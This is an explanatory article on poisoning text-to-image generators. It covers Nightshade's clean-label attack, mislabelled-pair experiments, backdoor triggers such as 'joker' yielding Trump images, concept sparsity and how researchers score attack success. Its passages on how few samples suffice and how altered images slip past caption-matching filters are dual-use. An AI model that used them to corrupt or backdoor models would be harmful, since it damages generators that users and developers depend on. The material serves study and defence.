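# How poisoned training data makes text-to-image models fail

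## How image generators learn from captions and what poisoned data changes

A text-to-image model draws pictures from written prompts. Developers train it on very large collections of captioned images, mostly gathered from the web, and it learns from them what to draw for a word such as "dog". Data poisoning means adding misleading pairs of images and captions to the collection so that the model learns something false. Some artists do this because they object to companies training on their work without permission. In January 2024, a team at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool they can use for this.

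A month before that release, two media scholars at Australian universities described what users of a poisoned generator might see. In *Data poisoning*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, Thomson and Angus (2023) imagined someone asking for a red balloon against a blue sky and getting an egg, then trying again and getting a watermelon. A request for a picture in the style of Monet might produce one in the style of Picasso. Earlier models' trouble with hands could return, dogs might have six legs, and couches might be deformed. They wrote that more poisoned images would do more damage, and that the damage would spread to related words, so poisoned pictures of a Ferrari would also spoil prompts for other makes of car.

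The article reports no experiment of its own. These are predictions, worded with "might" and "could", and some are better founded than others because they follow almost directly from the way a generator learns. In May 2024, The Conversation's *Computer science culture often means anybody's data is fair game* gave another of Angus's examples, a bull that turns into a horse, and reported that he doubted poisoning would have a huge impact on the most popular companies.

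### One picture of a dog, from caption to trained model

Most poisoning experiments use latent diffusion models, the design that the Stable Diffusion family follows. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced it in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). "Diffusion" refers to the training method, in which a program adds random noise to an image and a neural network learns to remove it. "Latent" means that this is done on a compressed version of the image.

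A training example might be a photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog running in snow". An image encoder, trained beforehand, compresses the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent. Rombach and colleagues tried several degrees of compression; at a factor of 8, a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The latent keeps the picture's content and layout but loses detail that people would hardly notice. A text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match.

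The training program then picks a random step $t$, mixes a corresponding amount of noise into the latent, and passes the result to the denoising network together with the step number and the caption vectors. The network has to guess the noise. The program compares the guess with the noise it really added and nudges the network's weights so as to shrink the squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

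Here $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent, $\tau(y)$ the encoded caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction of the noise. Training repeats this step for hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs.

The caption hardly matters when the noise is light and the dog still shows through, but it becomes the best clue to the picture when heavy noise leaves almost nothing of the photograph. A good guess then depends on what pictures with "dog" in their captions usually look like. The program uses the same associations to draw a new picture. It starts from pure noise, the network removes a little at a time using the prompt as its clue, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

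The words enter this process through layers that Rombach and colleagues added to the denoising network, called cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network computes a query ($Q$) for each location in the picture, and a key ($K$) and a value ($V$) for each word. The length of these vectors, $d$, only sets the scale. The more strongly a location's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the location takes in. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024), a review of image generators, calls the result a "soft alignment" between the prompt and the regions of the image, because each location draws on all the words to some degree. Researchers can plot a single word's weights across the picture as a greyscale map. In an unpoisoned model, the map for "dog" shows the outline of a dog.

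Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder along with the denoising network, but Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, point out that the developers of models like Stable Diffusion usually hold both encoders fixed. Training on false captions then changes only the denoising network, whose cross-attention layers, according to Ding and colleagues, link words to pictures. SDXL, the Stable Diffusion model used in many published examples of poisoning, has more of these layers than its predecessors. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, describe a denoising network three times as large and a second text encoder, but the same principle applies.

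### What a false pair teaches

Now suppose the photograph shows a cat but the caption still reads "a dog running in snow". Training proceeds as before, because nothing in the formula checks whether the caption is true. The latent is now that of a cat, so under heavy noise the network's error is smaller if its guess leans towards a cat. Researchers call "dog" the target concept, whose images the poisoning is meant to corrupt, and "cat" the destination concept, which the model is meant to draw instead.

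A single false pair changes almost nothing. The squared error gives a rough idea of how many are needed to change what the model draws. The guess that minimises this error is an average of all the images that could lie under the noise, weighted by how likely each one is given the caption. A network that had learned its data perfectly would therefore draw cats for "dog" about as often as "dog" captions were paired with cats in training.

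*From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment close to that simple case, which altered only the training data and not the training procedure. The researchers took a set of photographs in ten classes, stamped a small pattern on some that didn't show garbage trucks, and captioned those "A photo of a garbage truck". These false pairs made up 10% of the whole set, or roughly half of all the garbage-truck captions if the ten classes are about equal in size. When the researchers prompted the resulting Stable Diffusion model for a garbage truck, about 54% of the images showed something else. Image quality for the other prompts hardly changed.

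Web data vary more than a dataset with ten tidy classes, and that variation may help the attacker. In *Nightshade*, the paper behind the Chicago tool, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue that unpoisoned images of a concept differ so much in wording, composition and visual features that the adjustments they cause in the model partly cancel one another. Poison samples that all push the model in the same direction therefore have a larger effect than their number suggests. This is part of the paper's explanation for why Nightshade works with about 100 samples per concept.

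Cross-attention maps show the changed association directly. Ding and colleagues updated three copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 20,000 pairs each. One copy had clean data, one had 200 samples that tied "fish" to bicycles, and one had 200 that tied "bird" to chandeliers. They prompted all three for "a photo of bird" from the same random starting noise. The clean copy and the fish copy drew a bird, and the map for the word "bird" traced its outline. In the third copy, the map for "bird" picked out a chandelier. Shan and colleagues found the same with "hat" and a banana, and with "handbag" and a fork. These few examples don't establish how often this happens, but they show that the poisoned model can still draw competently and now associates the word with a different object.

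### Kinds of poison and where it enters

Ding and colleagues' bird example also illustrates the difference between two kinds of poison. A photograph of a chandelier with the caption "bird" is dirty-label poison, because the mismatch is visible to anyone who looks at the pair. A photograph of a bird with the same caption is clean-label poison if someone has altered its pixels slightly so that the image encoder produces a latent resembling a chandelier's. This works because the denoising network receives only the latent, so it trains on data resembling a chandelier's even though a person looking at the photograph sees a bird.

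Shawn Shan, the lead author of the Nightshade paper, told Keegan, in *Meet Nightshade*, that dirty-label samples are "fairly easy to remove". In his team's tests, an automatic filter that scores how well captions match images caught 89% of the dirty-label samples and 47% of the clean-label ones, while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean data. "Clean-label" has a slightly different meaning in the wider security literature, where NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines clean-label attacks as those in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. Someone who posts pictures online usually writes the captions too, so in work on image generators the term has come to mean that the caption appears to match the image.

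Another difference concerns what the user has to type. Nightshade needs no special cue: anyone who asks a successfully poisoned model for a dog is likely to get the wrong picture. A backdoor, by contrast, stays hidden until the prompt contains a particular word or phrase, the trigger. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, show a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a backdoor that makes it draw Donald Trump when the prompt says "joker". Researchers have planted backdoors outside the diffusion family as well. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) covers autoregressive generators, which produce an image piece by piece as a language model produces text, and its poison samples pair prompts that contain a trigger with images that carry a logo or symbol. (Pan and colleagues also call their stamped pattern a trigger, but it sits in the training pictures, and the user types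 an ordinary prompt.)

Poison can enter a model at several stages of training. One is training from scratch, where models like Stable Diffusion learn from web collections of 500 million to 5 billion images that get little screening. Developers rarely train from scratch because it is expensive. Shan and colleagues estimate that the first Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of processor time, or 600,000 US dollars. Developers more often update an existing model with new data, which is called continued training. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were all made from earlier versions this way. In either case, as Shan confirmed to Keegan, a poisoned image can only affect a model if developers collect it after someone has posted it, because pictures already in a training set don't change.

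In personalisation, someone trains a finished model further on a much smaller set of pictures, perhaps 10 to 20 by one artist, to imitate the style. Glaze and Mist, two tools that predate Nightshade, target this stage. They are designed for cases where most of those pictures carry the protective alteration. The damage stays in the local copy, whereas poison in the base model reaches everyone who uses it.

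Preference tuning is the newest entry point for poisoned data. Developers collect comparisons in which people choose the better of two images for a prompt, then train the model towards the preferred kind. An attacker can poison this stage with rigged comparisons. These datasets are far smaller than the web collections because human judgments cost money. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 generators released between July 2023 and December 2025. Of these, every model released since August 2025 with a public technical report used preference tuning, and they found no report of it in any model from before May 2025. They also mention that an attacker can influence a generator's data indirectly, by poisoning the captioning programs that some developers use to write new captions for their images.

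Duan and colleagues' survey gives two reasons to be careful when applying results from older experiments to newer generators. First, since late 2024, most of the models whose design they could establish have used a transformer, the architecture that language models use, for denoising instead of the U-Net in SDXL and its relatives. Second, a later stage of training can undo the effects of an earlier one. When they gave their "joker" model a round of preference tuning on clean data, the backdoor gradually weakened. Testing a model immediately after poisoning may therefore overstate how much of the effect would survive in a finished product.

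### The errors, and which of them the mechanism explains

In an identity swap, the model draws a different kind of thing from the one the prompt names, such as a cow for "car" or the egg that Thomson and Angus imagined in place of a balloon. In style confusion, it uses the wrong art style, such as drawing a cartoon when the prompt asks for cubism. One would expect both errors from false pairs, which label pictures of the destination concept with the target's name.

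Malformed anatomy, where the subject is right but the body is impossible, is harder to explain. Shan and colleagues' sample images include a six-legged dog, but their poison consisted of images made to register as some other ordinary concept, with no deformed dogs for the model to copy. Perhaps a partly overwritten word pulls the image toward two concepts at once, but that is a guess. Unpoisoned generators also draw extra limbs and fingers, so a six-legged dog is much weaker evidence of poisoning than a cow generated from a prompt for a car.

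Bleed-through is damage to prompts that nobody poisoned but that are related to a poisoned one. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog", their model also failed on "puppy" and "husky". After they poisoned "fantasy art", it failed on prompts that named Michael Whelan, a painter of fantasy scenes. This happens partly because the text encoder gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings, so changing how the network responds to one word also changes how it responds to similar words. That may not fully explain the failure on Whelan's name, because the vectors for "fantasy art" and related phrases can be far apart.

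Implosion, which Thomson and Angus did not list, occurs when poisoning many concepts leaves a model unable to draw meaningful images for prompts in general. Ding and colleagues poisoned up to 500 common nouns in one model, then prompted it for a seashell and a balloon. They had not poisoned either word or anything close in meaning, but the images became incoherent and the cross-attention maps turned into scattered noise. Under NIST's general scheme, this would be availability poisoning, which degrades a whole model indiscriminately. A swap that affects only one concept is closer to what NIST calls targeted poisoning.

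### Why a few hundred samples can matter among millions

For years, training sets seemed too large to poison. Attacks on image classifiers had needed to corrupt between 5% and 20% of the data, and one earlier backdoor for diffusion models needed half. Even 1% of a web-scale collection is millions of pictures. Shan and colleagues argued that poison aimed at a concept such as "dragon" only has to compete with the pictures of dragons and closely related things, which are a tiny part of the collection. They call this property concept sparsity.

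They measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million image and caption pairs that developers often use for training. Treating every noun in the captions as a concept, they counted how many captions contained it. Over 92% of the concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images, or fewer than 240,000. They also looked up ten words that people often use in prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and repeated the count with captions of similar meaning included. Five of the ten show the range:

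| Concept | Share of captions with the word | Share including related concepts |
|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% |
| neon | 0.024% | 0.93% |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% |

"Dragon", at 0.049%, is more common than the great majority of nouns, yet it has only about 294,000 images. The last column matters because images of related concepts also help preserve a word's meaning. "Neon" is a rarer word than "fantasy" but has about twenty times as much related material. When Shan and colleagues attacked 15 objects of varying rarity, the rarer ones were easier to poison, and the attack's success correlated more closely with the count that included related concepts than with the word count alone.

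A sparse concept can still have many training images. The abstract of the Nightshade paper puts the number for a typical concept "on the order of thousands", which fits the model that the team trained from scratch on a million pairs but not LAION-Aesthetic, where 0.04% of the dataset is 240,000 images. A hundred poison samples would be a tiny fraction of those. They would make up a much larger share of the data in continued training, where Shan and colleagues updated pretrained models with 100,000 clean pairs at a time. If "fantasy" appears in those pairs at the same rate as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 40 of them mention it, and a hundred poison samples would outnumber them by more than two to one. The poison samples would still have to overcome what the model had learned before the update, from an average of 986,000 images per concept, counting related ones.

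## How researchers score a wrong image

The success rate of a poisoning experiment depends on how the researchers decide that an image is wrong. In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues judged images in two ways, with a classifier and with human ratings. In their default test, they gave a poisoned model a plain prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", and generated 1,000 images from different random starting noise.

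### Attack success by classifier

CLIP converts images and texts into vectors, and is trained to make an image's vector more similar to that of a matching caption than to those of other captions. To use it as a classifier, researchers supply a list of labels and choose the label whose vector is most similar to the image's. Shan and colleagues used 91 objects and 30 art styles as labels. They defined attack success as the percentage of images to which CLIP assigned any concept other than the target.

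This definition counts any wrong label as a success, whichever concept the attacker was aiming for. If an attacker wants "dog" to produce cats, a picture that CLIP labels "toaster" counts as much as one it labels "cat". A rate of 90% means that the model has mostly stopped drawing recognisable dogs. Checking whether it draws cats instead requires looking at the images or counting the labels. CLIP also has to choose from a list with no "none of these" option, so a meaningless smear of colour usually counts as a success too.

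This measure mostly misses malformed anatomy. A six-legged dog is still more like "dog" than "toaster", and Shan and colleagues mention such a dog among the images that the classifier accepted as correct. With styles, the classifier can also reject correct images. The paper's list has separate entries for "Cubism", "Analytical Cubism" and "Synthetic Cubism", so a good cubist painting might count as style confusion. Such mistakes may partly explain why unpoisoned models don't score zero. CLIP accepted more than 92% of the images from the four clean models, which means an "attack success rate" of up to 8% with no attack.

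### Attack success by human rating

For the other definition, Shan and colleagues recruited 185 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person saw 20 randomly chosen images and rated how accurately the prompt described each one, on a five-point scale from "not accurate at all" to "very accurate". Attack success was the share of images given one of the two lowest ratings, "not accurate at all" or "not very accurate", so an image with the middle rating counted as a failed attack.

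Human raters can reject a blurred image without naming its subject, and they notice errors such as extra legs. In the simple dirty-label attack, their ratings generally gave higher attack success rates than CLIP did. But if raters are asked only whether an image is accurate, each must decide whether a six-legged dog is an inaccurate picture of a dog or an accurate picture of a strange one. Shan and colleagues asked separately whether the correctly classified images were usable, but they report no figure for how closely the raters agreed.

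Other studies of image generators have found ways round both problems. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asked raters two yes/no questions about each picture, whether it matched the prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that they wouldn't mix the two judgments. Three people rated each image, and all three gave the same answer on 85.1% of them. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) began by asking raters to list every object they could recognise. In a poisoning study, raters answering that question would also name the destination concept, such as "cat", without anyone suggesting it. In *GenEval*, pairs of raters agreed 88% of the time about whether an image was correct, so even careful human scoring has some noise.

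### Scores for matching and realism

Researchers also use CLIP without a list of labels, as an alignment score. This is the cosine similarity between the vector of the image, $e_I$, and that of its prompt, $e_T$:

$$s = \frac{e_I \cdot e_T}{\lVert e_I\rVert\,\lVert e_T\rVert}$$

The useful range of scores is narrow. In Shan and colleagues' tests, unpoisoned SDXL averaged 0.33, and a model that output random noise still got 0.20. No score naturally separates right images from wrong ones, so Ding and colleagues had to choose a threshold. They chose 0.236, which 90% of images from a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 exceeded. That model's average was 0.273. A clean model of that type therefore fails the test about 10% of the time.

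The cut-off can also pass images that no person would accept. Many of the pictures from Ding and colleagues' poisoned copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 were a single block of colour, but between 71.5% and 85.4% of those models' images scored above the cut-off of 0.236, so it seems likely that some of the blocks passed. The damage showed up in an aesthetic score, which a small network predicts from CLIP's vector for the image. Fewer than 30% of the images reached the threshold for that score. But an aesthetic score can't replace the alignment score because, as *ReNO* (2024) points out, the predictor never receives the prompt. An attractive picture of a cat would score well even if the prompt was "dog". Ding and colleagues therefore counted the images that passed both tests.

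FID has the same blind spot and applies only to whole sets of images. A pretrained recognition network turns every real and every generated picture into a list of features. FID then compares the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary within each set and which ones vary together, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. FID is the squared distance between the two averages plus a term for the difference in spread, and it is zero when the averages and the spreads match exactly.

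Shan and colleagues computed FID from 20,000 images, using captions and photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Clean SDXL scored 15.0 and random noise scored 49.4, so FID is a reasonable way to detect implosion, which is what they used it for. But it is nearly useless for detecting identity swaps. If a model drew a realistic cat for every "dog" and a realistic dog for every "cat", the full set of pictures, and therefore the FID, could be much the same as before. Ding and colleagues did not use FID, citing earlier work that found it a poor measure of visual quality.

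### Tests for named objects

An object detector, a program that finds and labels the things in a picture, gives a more specific result. Ghosh and colleagues used one to build GenEval, which has 553 prompts made from templates. The simplest prompts are "a photo of a" followed by one object, and others specify numbers, colours or positions. The detector, which learned 80 kinds of object from the COCO dataset, looks for the objects named in the prompt, and further steps check their count, position and colour. Each image passes or fails as a whole, and GenEval gives a reason for each failure, such as a missing object.

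An object detector can find nothing in a smear of colour, whereas CLIP used as a classifier must choose a label. GenEval, which uses a detector, agreed with human raters on 83% of images, against 80% for a CLIP score with a tuned threshold. Its advantage came from complicated prompts. The tuned CLIP score did slightly better on prompts that name a single object, which are the usual kind in poisoning experiments. GenEval is a poor choice for studying style confusion because it has no prompts about art styles and its detector had trouble with clip art and other simple drawings. It also checks whether a dog is present but not whether the dog has the right number of legs.

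The 83% has not held up for newer generators. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgments on eight models and compared them with the automatic scores. GenEval gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 44.8%, and people gave it 42.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GenEval's score was 75.4%, 17.7 points below the 93.1% people gave. Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to a change in the pictures. Dining tables in COCO, for example, usually appear from above with chairs or people around them, and the detector failed to find a correctly drawn table that didn't look like that. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way of steering generators, reports a similar problem. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of the paper's images that GenEval had failed and accepted 190. That check relied on one model to correct another, but its result is consistent with the human study.

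The usual replacement is a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in text. One method, VQAScore, uses a single question that contains the whole prompt. Soft-TIFA, developed by Kamath and colleagues, uses a separate question for each object, attribute and relation and combines the answers. In their tests with the same underlying model, Soft-TIFA ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time and VQAScore did so 92.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Separate questions would suit poisoning research, since researchers could ask both "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a cat?" about the same image.

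Detectors are still useful. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompts that say what a picture should leave out, scores each image by running a detector on it once. On 600 human-labelled images, this method did about as well as the best vision-language judge, with overlapping margins of error. Both approaches mainly test whether the right things are present. *DynEval* (2026) introduces a model that scores prompt match and image quality together, so in principle it can tell a well-formed dog from a malformed one.

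### Detectors for malformed bodies

Most work on automatic anatomy checks concerns people. In *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) collected 37,554 images of people generated by SDXL, DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. Annotators marked local faults, which are badly drawn parts such as a hand with overlong fingers, and global faults, which are missing or extra parts such as a third arm. The researchers trained a separate detector for each kind. They included photographs of real people with no faults marked, so that the detectors would learn not to flag normal bodies.

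The detectors' accuracy varied widely by body part. Wang and colleagues measured it with average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the faults, puts boxes in roughly the right places and raises fewer false alarms. The detector for local faults scored 74.5 on hands and 28.1 on legs. The other detector scored 37.5 on extra legs on people. Scores were also lower on images from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, which make fewer mistakes, than on images from SDXL.

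The general-purpose alternatives did worse. Wang and colleagues tested how well several models could rank faulty images above sound ones. Two models trained to predict which images people prefer scored below 50%, worse than guessing. GPT-4o and another vision-language model, LLaVA, did fairly well on DALL-E 2's obvious faults but scored near 50% on the more advanced generators. Showing GPT-4o four examples with the faults highlighted didn't help.

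More recently, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *ArtifactLens*. They agree that vision-language models are bad at this task without preparation, but their system splits the task into narrow questions, such as whether a person has an extra arm. It crops the picture around each person, gives the model ten labelled examples that resemble the picture, and flags the image if any answer is yes. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it beat the best specially trained detector by 8% on a measure that combines missed faults with false alarms, and it needed only a tenth of the labelled data. The examples may have helped here because there were more of them and the system chose them to suit each picture, though the underlying model was also newer.

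Burgess and colleagues also tested existing detectors on five collections of faulty human images and found that many did worse on collections they had not been trained on. A poisoned model may produce faults unlike those in any of the five, so researchers would have to check a detector against human ratings before relying on it. A detector trained on people is no use for images of dogs. Burgess and colleagues report that their approach also greatly improves detection of malformed animals, which makes it the more promising of the two for dogs.

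### Cross-attention maps

The measures described so far apply to the finished picture. Cross-attention maps, like the one that highlighted a chandelier for "bird", can help explain an identity swap. Researchers make them by averaging a word's attention weights over all the steps of generation. If the picture is bad but the map for "dog" still has the outline of a dog, the fault is probably not in what the model associates with the word.

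Researchers need access to the inside of the model to make these maps, which rules out most commercial generators. Someone also has to interpret the maps. Ding and colleagues inspected theirs by eye to confirm that most of those from imploded models looked like scattered noise, but they didn't turn that judgment into a score. A map for a six-legged dog would presumably still show a dog, since the word matches the animal, so it wouldn't reveal the extra legs.

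### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose someone has poisoned "dog" so that it produces cats, and the model generates 100 images for "a photo of a dog". Fifty are good cats, 20 are malformed dogs, 15 are unrecognisable and 15 are good dogs. Suppose also that each instrument performs its own task without error, and that human raters give half of the malformed dogs one of the two lowest ratings.

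| Instrument | Cats (50) | Malformed dogs (20) | Unrecognisable (15) | Good dogs (15) | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP as classifier | 50 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 65% |
| Human ratings of accuracy | 50 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 75% |
| Object detector looking for a dog | 50 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 65% |
| Detector for malformed animals | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Vision-language model asked "Is there a dog?" and "Is it well formed?" | 50 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 85% |

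All five percentages describe the same 100 pictures. Fifty of them show cats, the destination concept, but none of the percentages measures that share. The table would be the same if those 50 pictures showed toasters instead, so a researcher who wanted to know whether the attack had worked as planned would have to count the cats separately.

The CLIP alignment score is an average instead of a percentage. If good dogs score 0.27, malformed dogs 0.26, cats 0.22 and unrecognisable images 0.20, the average is about 0.23. A model that draws only good dogs would score clearly higher, at 0.27, but 100 pictures that are all slightly off could also average 0.23. A set of 100 images is too small for FID, which requires estimating how thousands of features vary together. In a larger set with the same mixture, the cats would raise FID only a little if the real photographs also included plenty of cats,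 and most of the increase would come from the unrecognisable images.

### Separating poison from ordinary failure

Even a perfect classifier can't show how many of a model's wrong pictures were caused by the poison. Researchers use a control model to estimate how many would have been wrong anyway. The control should start from the same model as the poisoned one and get the same training on the same clean data, because continued training can itself change how a model draws dogs. Ding and colleagues used such a control, a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 updated with as many pairs as the poisoned copies. If the classifier counts 65% of the poisoned model's pictures as wrong and 8% of the control's, the poison accounts for roughly 57 percentage points.

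The control matters even more for anatomy. In the five collections that Burgess and colleagues used, between 65% and 71% of the images contained a fault, even though ordinary generators had made them. These collections were made for studying faults, so the figures may not be typical. Still, a count of malformed bodies from a poisoned model would mean very little without the same count from its control.

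Subtracting the control's score also assumes that the scoring method is equally reliable for both models. GenEval's trouble with newer generators suggests that this may be false if poisoned models draw unusual pictures. *DefaultShift* (2026), a study of whether faster versions of image generators change details that the prompt leaves open, shows how to check. Measured against human labels for 300 images, its automatic scorer identified colours correctly in 93.3% of the original model's images and in 89.5% and 90.7% of those from two faster versions. These differences could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real drop of as much as 12 points. Shan and colleagues' human ratings provide a partial check of this kind, because people also judged the poisoned models' images.

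Scores also vary by chance. A clean model with an error rate of 8% gets about one picture in twelve wrong, so a single strange dog doesn't show that a model was poisoned. In 20 pictures, the clean model could easily make between zero and four errors. With 1,000, as in Shan and colleagues' default test, its measured rate would usually fall between about 6% and 10%. Chance also affects benchmarks with many prompts, though less. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that one image per prompt left random errors of about 1.3 and 2.4 points in the scores of two models, and that averaging four images per prompt cut these to 0.6 and 1.2. Researchers can also give the poisoned model and the control the same starting noise, as Ding and colleagues did, so that differences between paired pictures come from the training.

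Even a thousand images generated from one prompt can't show whether the model fails with other wordings. It might draw the wrong object for "a photo of a dog" but draw dogs correctly when the prompt is phrased differently. Shan and colleagues therefore wrote more than 300 other prompts for each concept, varying the object's setting, viewing angle, style or colour. They generated five images per prompt, and the classifier's success rate stayed within two points of the result for the plain prompt.

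The control needs to receive the varied prompts too, since some are hard for any model. When Ghosh and colleagues tested open models in 2023, the best one placed two objects in the requested positions only 15% of the time. Ambiguous words can also cause false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues changed "mouse" to "computer mouse" in their prompts, because a model that draws the animal for "mouse" hasn't made a mistake.

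## Experiments that poison one concept: wrong objects and wrong styles

Most measurements of wrong objects and wrong styles come from the Nightshade paper, which Shan and colleagues put online in October 2023 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They poisoned one concept at a time and counted how often the model then failed to draw it. They first used ordinary mislabelled pictures to test whether an attack on a single concept could work. Then they built Nightshade to get the same effect with fewer pictures and with captions that look correct.

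### Four models and 121 concepts

The researchers trained one of their four models, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on a million captioned images from Conceptual Captions, a public collection of web pictures. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, were already trained, and the researchers updated them with 100,000 clean image-caption pairs plus the poison. DeepFloyd is the only one of the four that denoises pixels instead of latents.

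The model trained from scratch had few clean images to offset the poison, an average of 2,260 per target concept, including images of related concepts. The finished models had already been trained on several hundred times as many, so one would expect them to be harder to poison.

The researchers targeted 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. They gave each target a destination concept, such as "cat" for "dog", and scored the results with CLIP and human raters.

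The researchers assumed that an attacker can add captioned images to the training data and has a copy of an openly available generator, but can't control the training itself. In the single-concept tests, they put the poison samples straight into the training set. The results therefore show the effect of having a certain number of poison samples in the set, but don't estimate how many pictures people would have to post online to get that many in.

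### Mislabelled pictures

The simpler attack used dirty-label pairs, such as a caption about a dog with a photograph of a cat. With 500 of these pairs added to the million clean ones, the attack on the model trained from scratch succeeded 82% of the time as judged by human raters and 77% as measured with CLIP. With 1,000 pairs, which made up only 0.1% of the training data, the rates were 98% and 92%.

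These rates are much higher than the share of false captions would suggest. If the model drew cats for "dog" only as often as its training data paired the two, 500 poison samples against 2,260 clean images would produce a cat about 18% of the time, and 1,000 would do so about 31% of the time. The two shares were much closer in Pan and colleagues' garbage truck experiment, where roughly half of the captions were false and 54% of the pictures were wrong.

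Part of the difference may come from how Shan and colleagues counted the clean images. The 2,260 include pictures of related things, and the number of captions with the target word itself could be far lower, as it is for "neon" in LAION-Aesthetic. The definition of attack success also matters, because it includes smeared or unrecognisable pictures as well as cats. The poison samples may also have had more influence per picture than the clean ones, as Shan and colleagues' argument that clean images partly cancel each other out would predict. The success rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

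As expected, the finished models needed more poison. With 750 mislabelled pairs, the success rate reached 85% by both measures, and with 1,000 it passed 90%. Shan's doctoral thesis, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (2025), includes a chapter on the same study. It shows sample pictures from SDXL in which damage to the target concept is apparent at 1,000 poison samples but not at 500.

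Styles were easier to corrupt than objects. Shan and colleagues suggest that this is because a style shows in the whole picture, while an object fills only part of it. This is plausible because the training program measures the network's error at every location in the image. If the caption mentions cubism and the picture is a cartoon, the model learns something false about the word "cubism" from every part of the picture. If the caption mentions a dog and the picture shows a cat on a sofa, only the part showing the cat does much to change the meaning of "dog", because the sofa has little to do with either animal.

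Some of the gap might also come from scoring. CLIP's style labels overlap, so it can more easily mark a correct style as wrong than a correct dog. Comparing the clean models' failure rates on styles and objects could check this.

### The same false lesson in a picture that looks right

Nightshade is a clean-label attack. To turn dogs into cats, it uses altered photographs of dogs with captions about dogs.

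The principle depends on how a model's image encoder represents pictures. The encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a many-dimensional "feature space". Pictures that the encoder treats as similar lie close together, so photographs of dogs tend to cluster, as do photographs of cats. Nightshade changes the pixels of a dog photograph so that its point ends up close to that of a cat picture, while limiting how different the photograph looks to people. Shan shows examples with a limit of 0.07 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people, on which identical pictures score zero.

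A network that learns from the encoder's numbers then gets nearly the same training example as it would from a cat picture with the dog's caption. (This explanation doesn't straightforwardly cover DeepFloyd, which has no latents, although Shan and colleagues report that the attack worked on that model too.)

One might expect the disguise to weaken the poison, because an altered dog can only approximate a cat's position in feature space. In the tests, however, Nightshade was much stronger than the mislabelled pictures:

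| Poison samples | Mislabelled pictures, model trained from scratch | Mislabelled pictures, updated models | Nightshade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | – | 70–80% |
| 200 | – | – | over 84% |
| 500 | 77% (CLIP), 82% (raters) | – | – |
| 750 | – | 85% | – |
| 1,000 | 92% (CLIP), 98% (raters) | over 90% | – |

In the model trained from scratch, 50 Nightshade samples did about as much damage as 500 mislabelled pictures, probably because the cat pictures Nightshade uses vary less. Cat pictures from the web include kittens, cartoon cats, cats in boxes and cats half hidden behind curtains, and each pushes the model in a slightly different direction. Nightshade steers its dog photographs towards pictures that an unpoisoned generator produced when prompted for a photo of a cat. These show cats as the generator most typically depicts them, so the poison samples reinforce one another.

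The Nightshade figures also show that the first 50 samples cause most of the damage. They bring the attack's success rate to at least 70%, so the next 150 can add at most 30 percentage points. Even with 200 samples, up to 16% of pictures may still count as correct.

An attack with a 75% success rate can still leave users with a picture of what they asked for, because many image services produce several pictures for each request. If each picture has an independent 75% chance of being wrong, someone who asks for four pictures of a dog will get at least one that passes as a dog about 68% of the time. At a success rate of 90%, that falls to 34%. Some of the pictures that pass would still have other faults, such as extra legs.

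### Who decides what a dog turns into

Several swaps from the paper have become standard examples of what poisoning does: dogs become cats, cars become cows, and cubist pictures become cartoons. Shan and colleagues chose each destination concept and made poison samples to match. Cars become cows because the researchers picked "cow", not because the two concepts are close together in the model.

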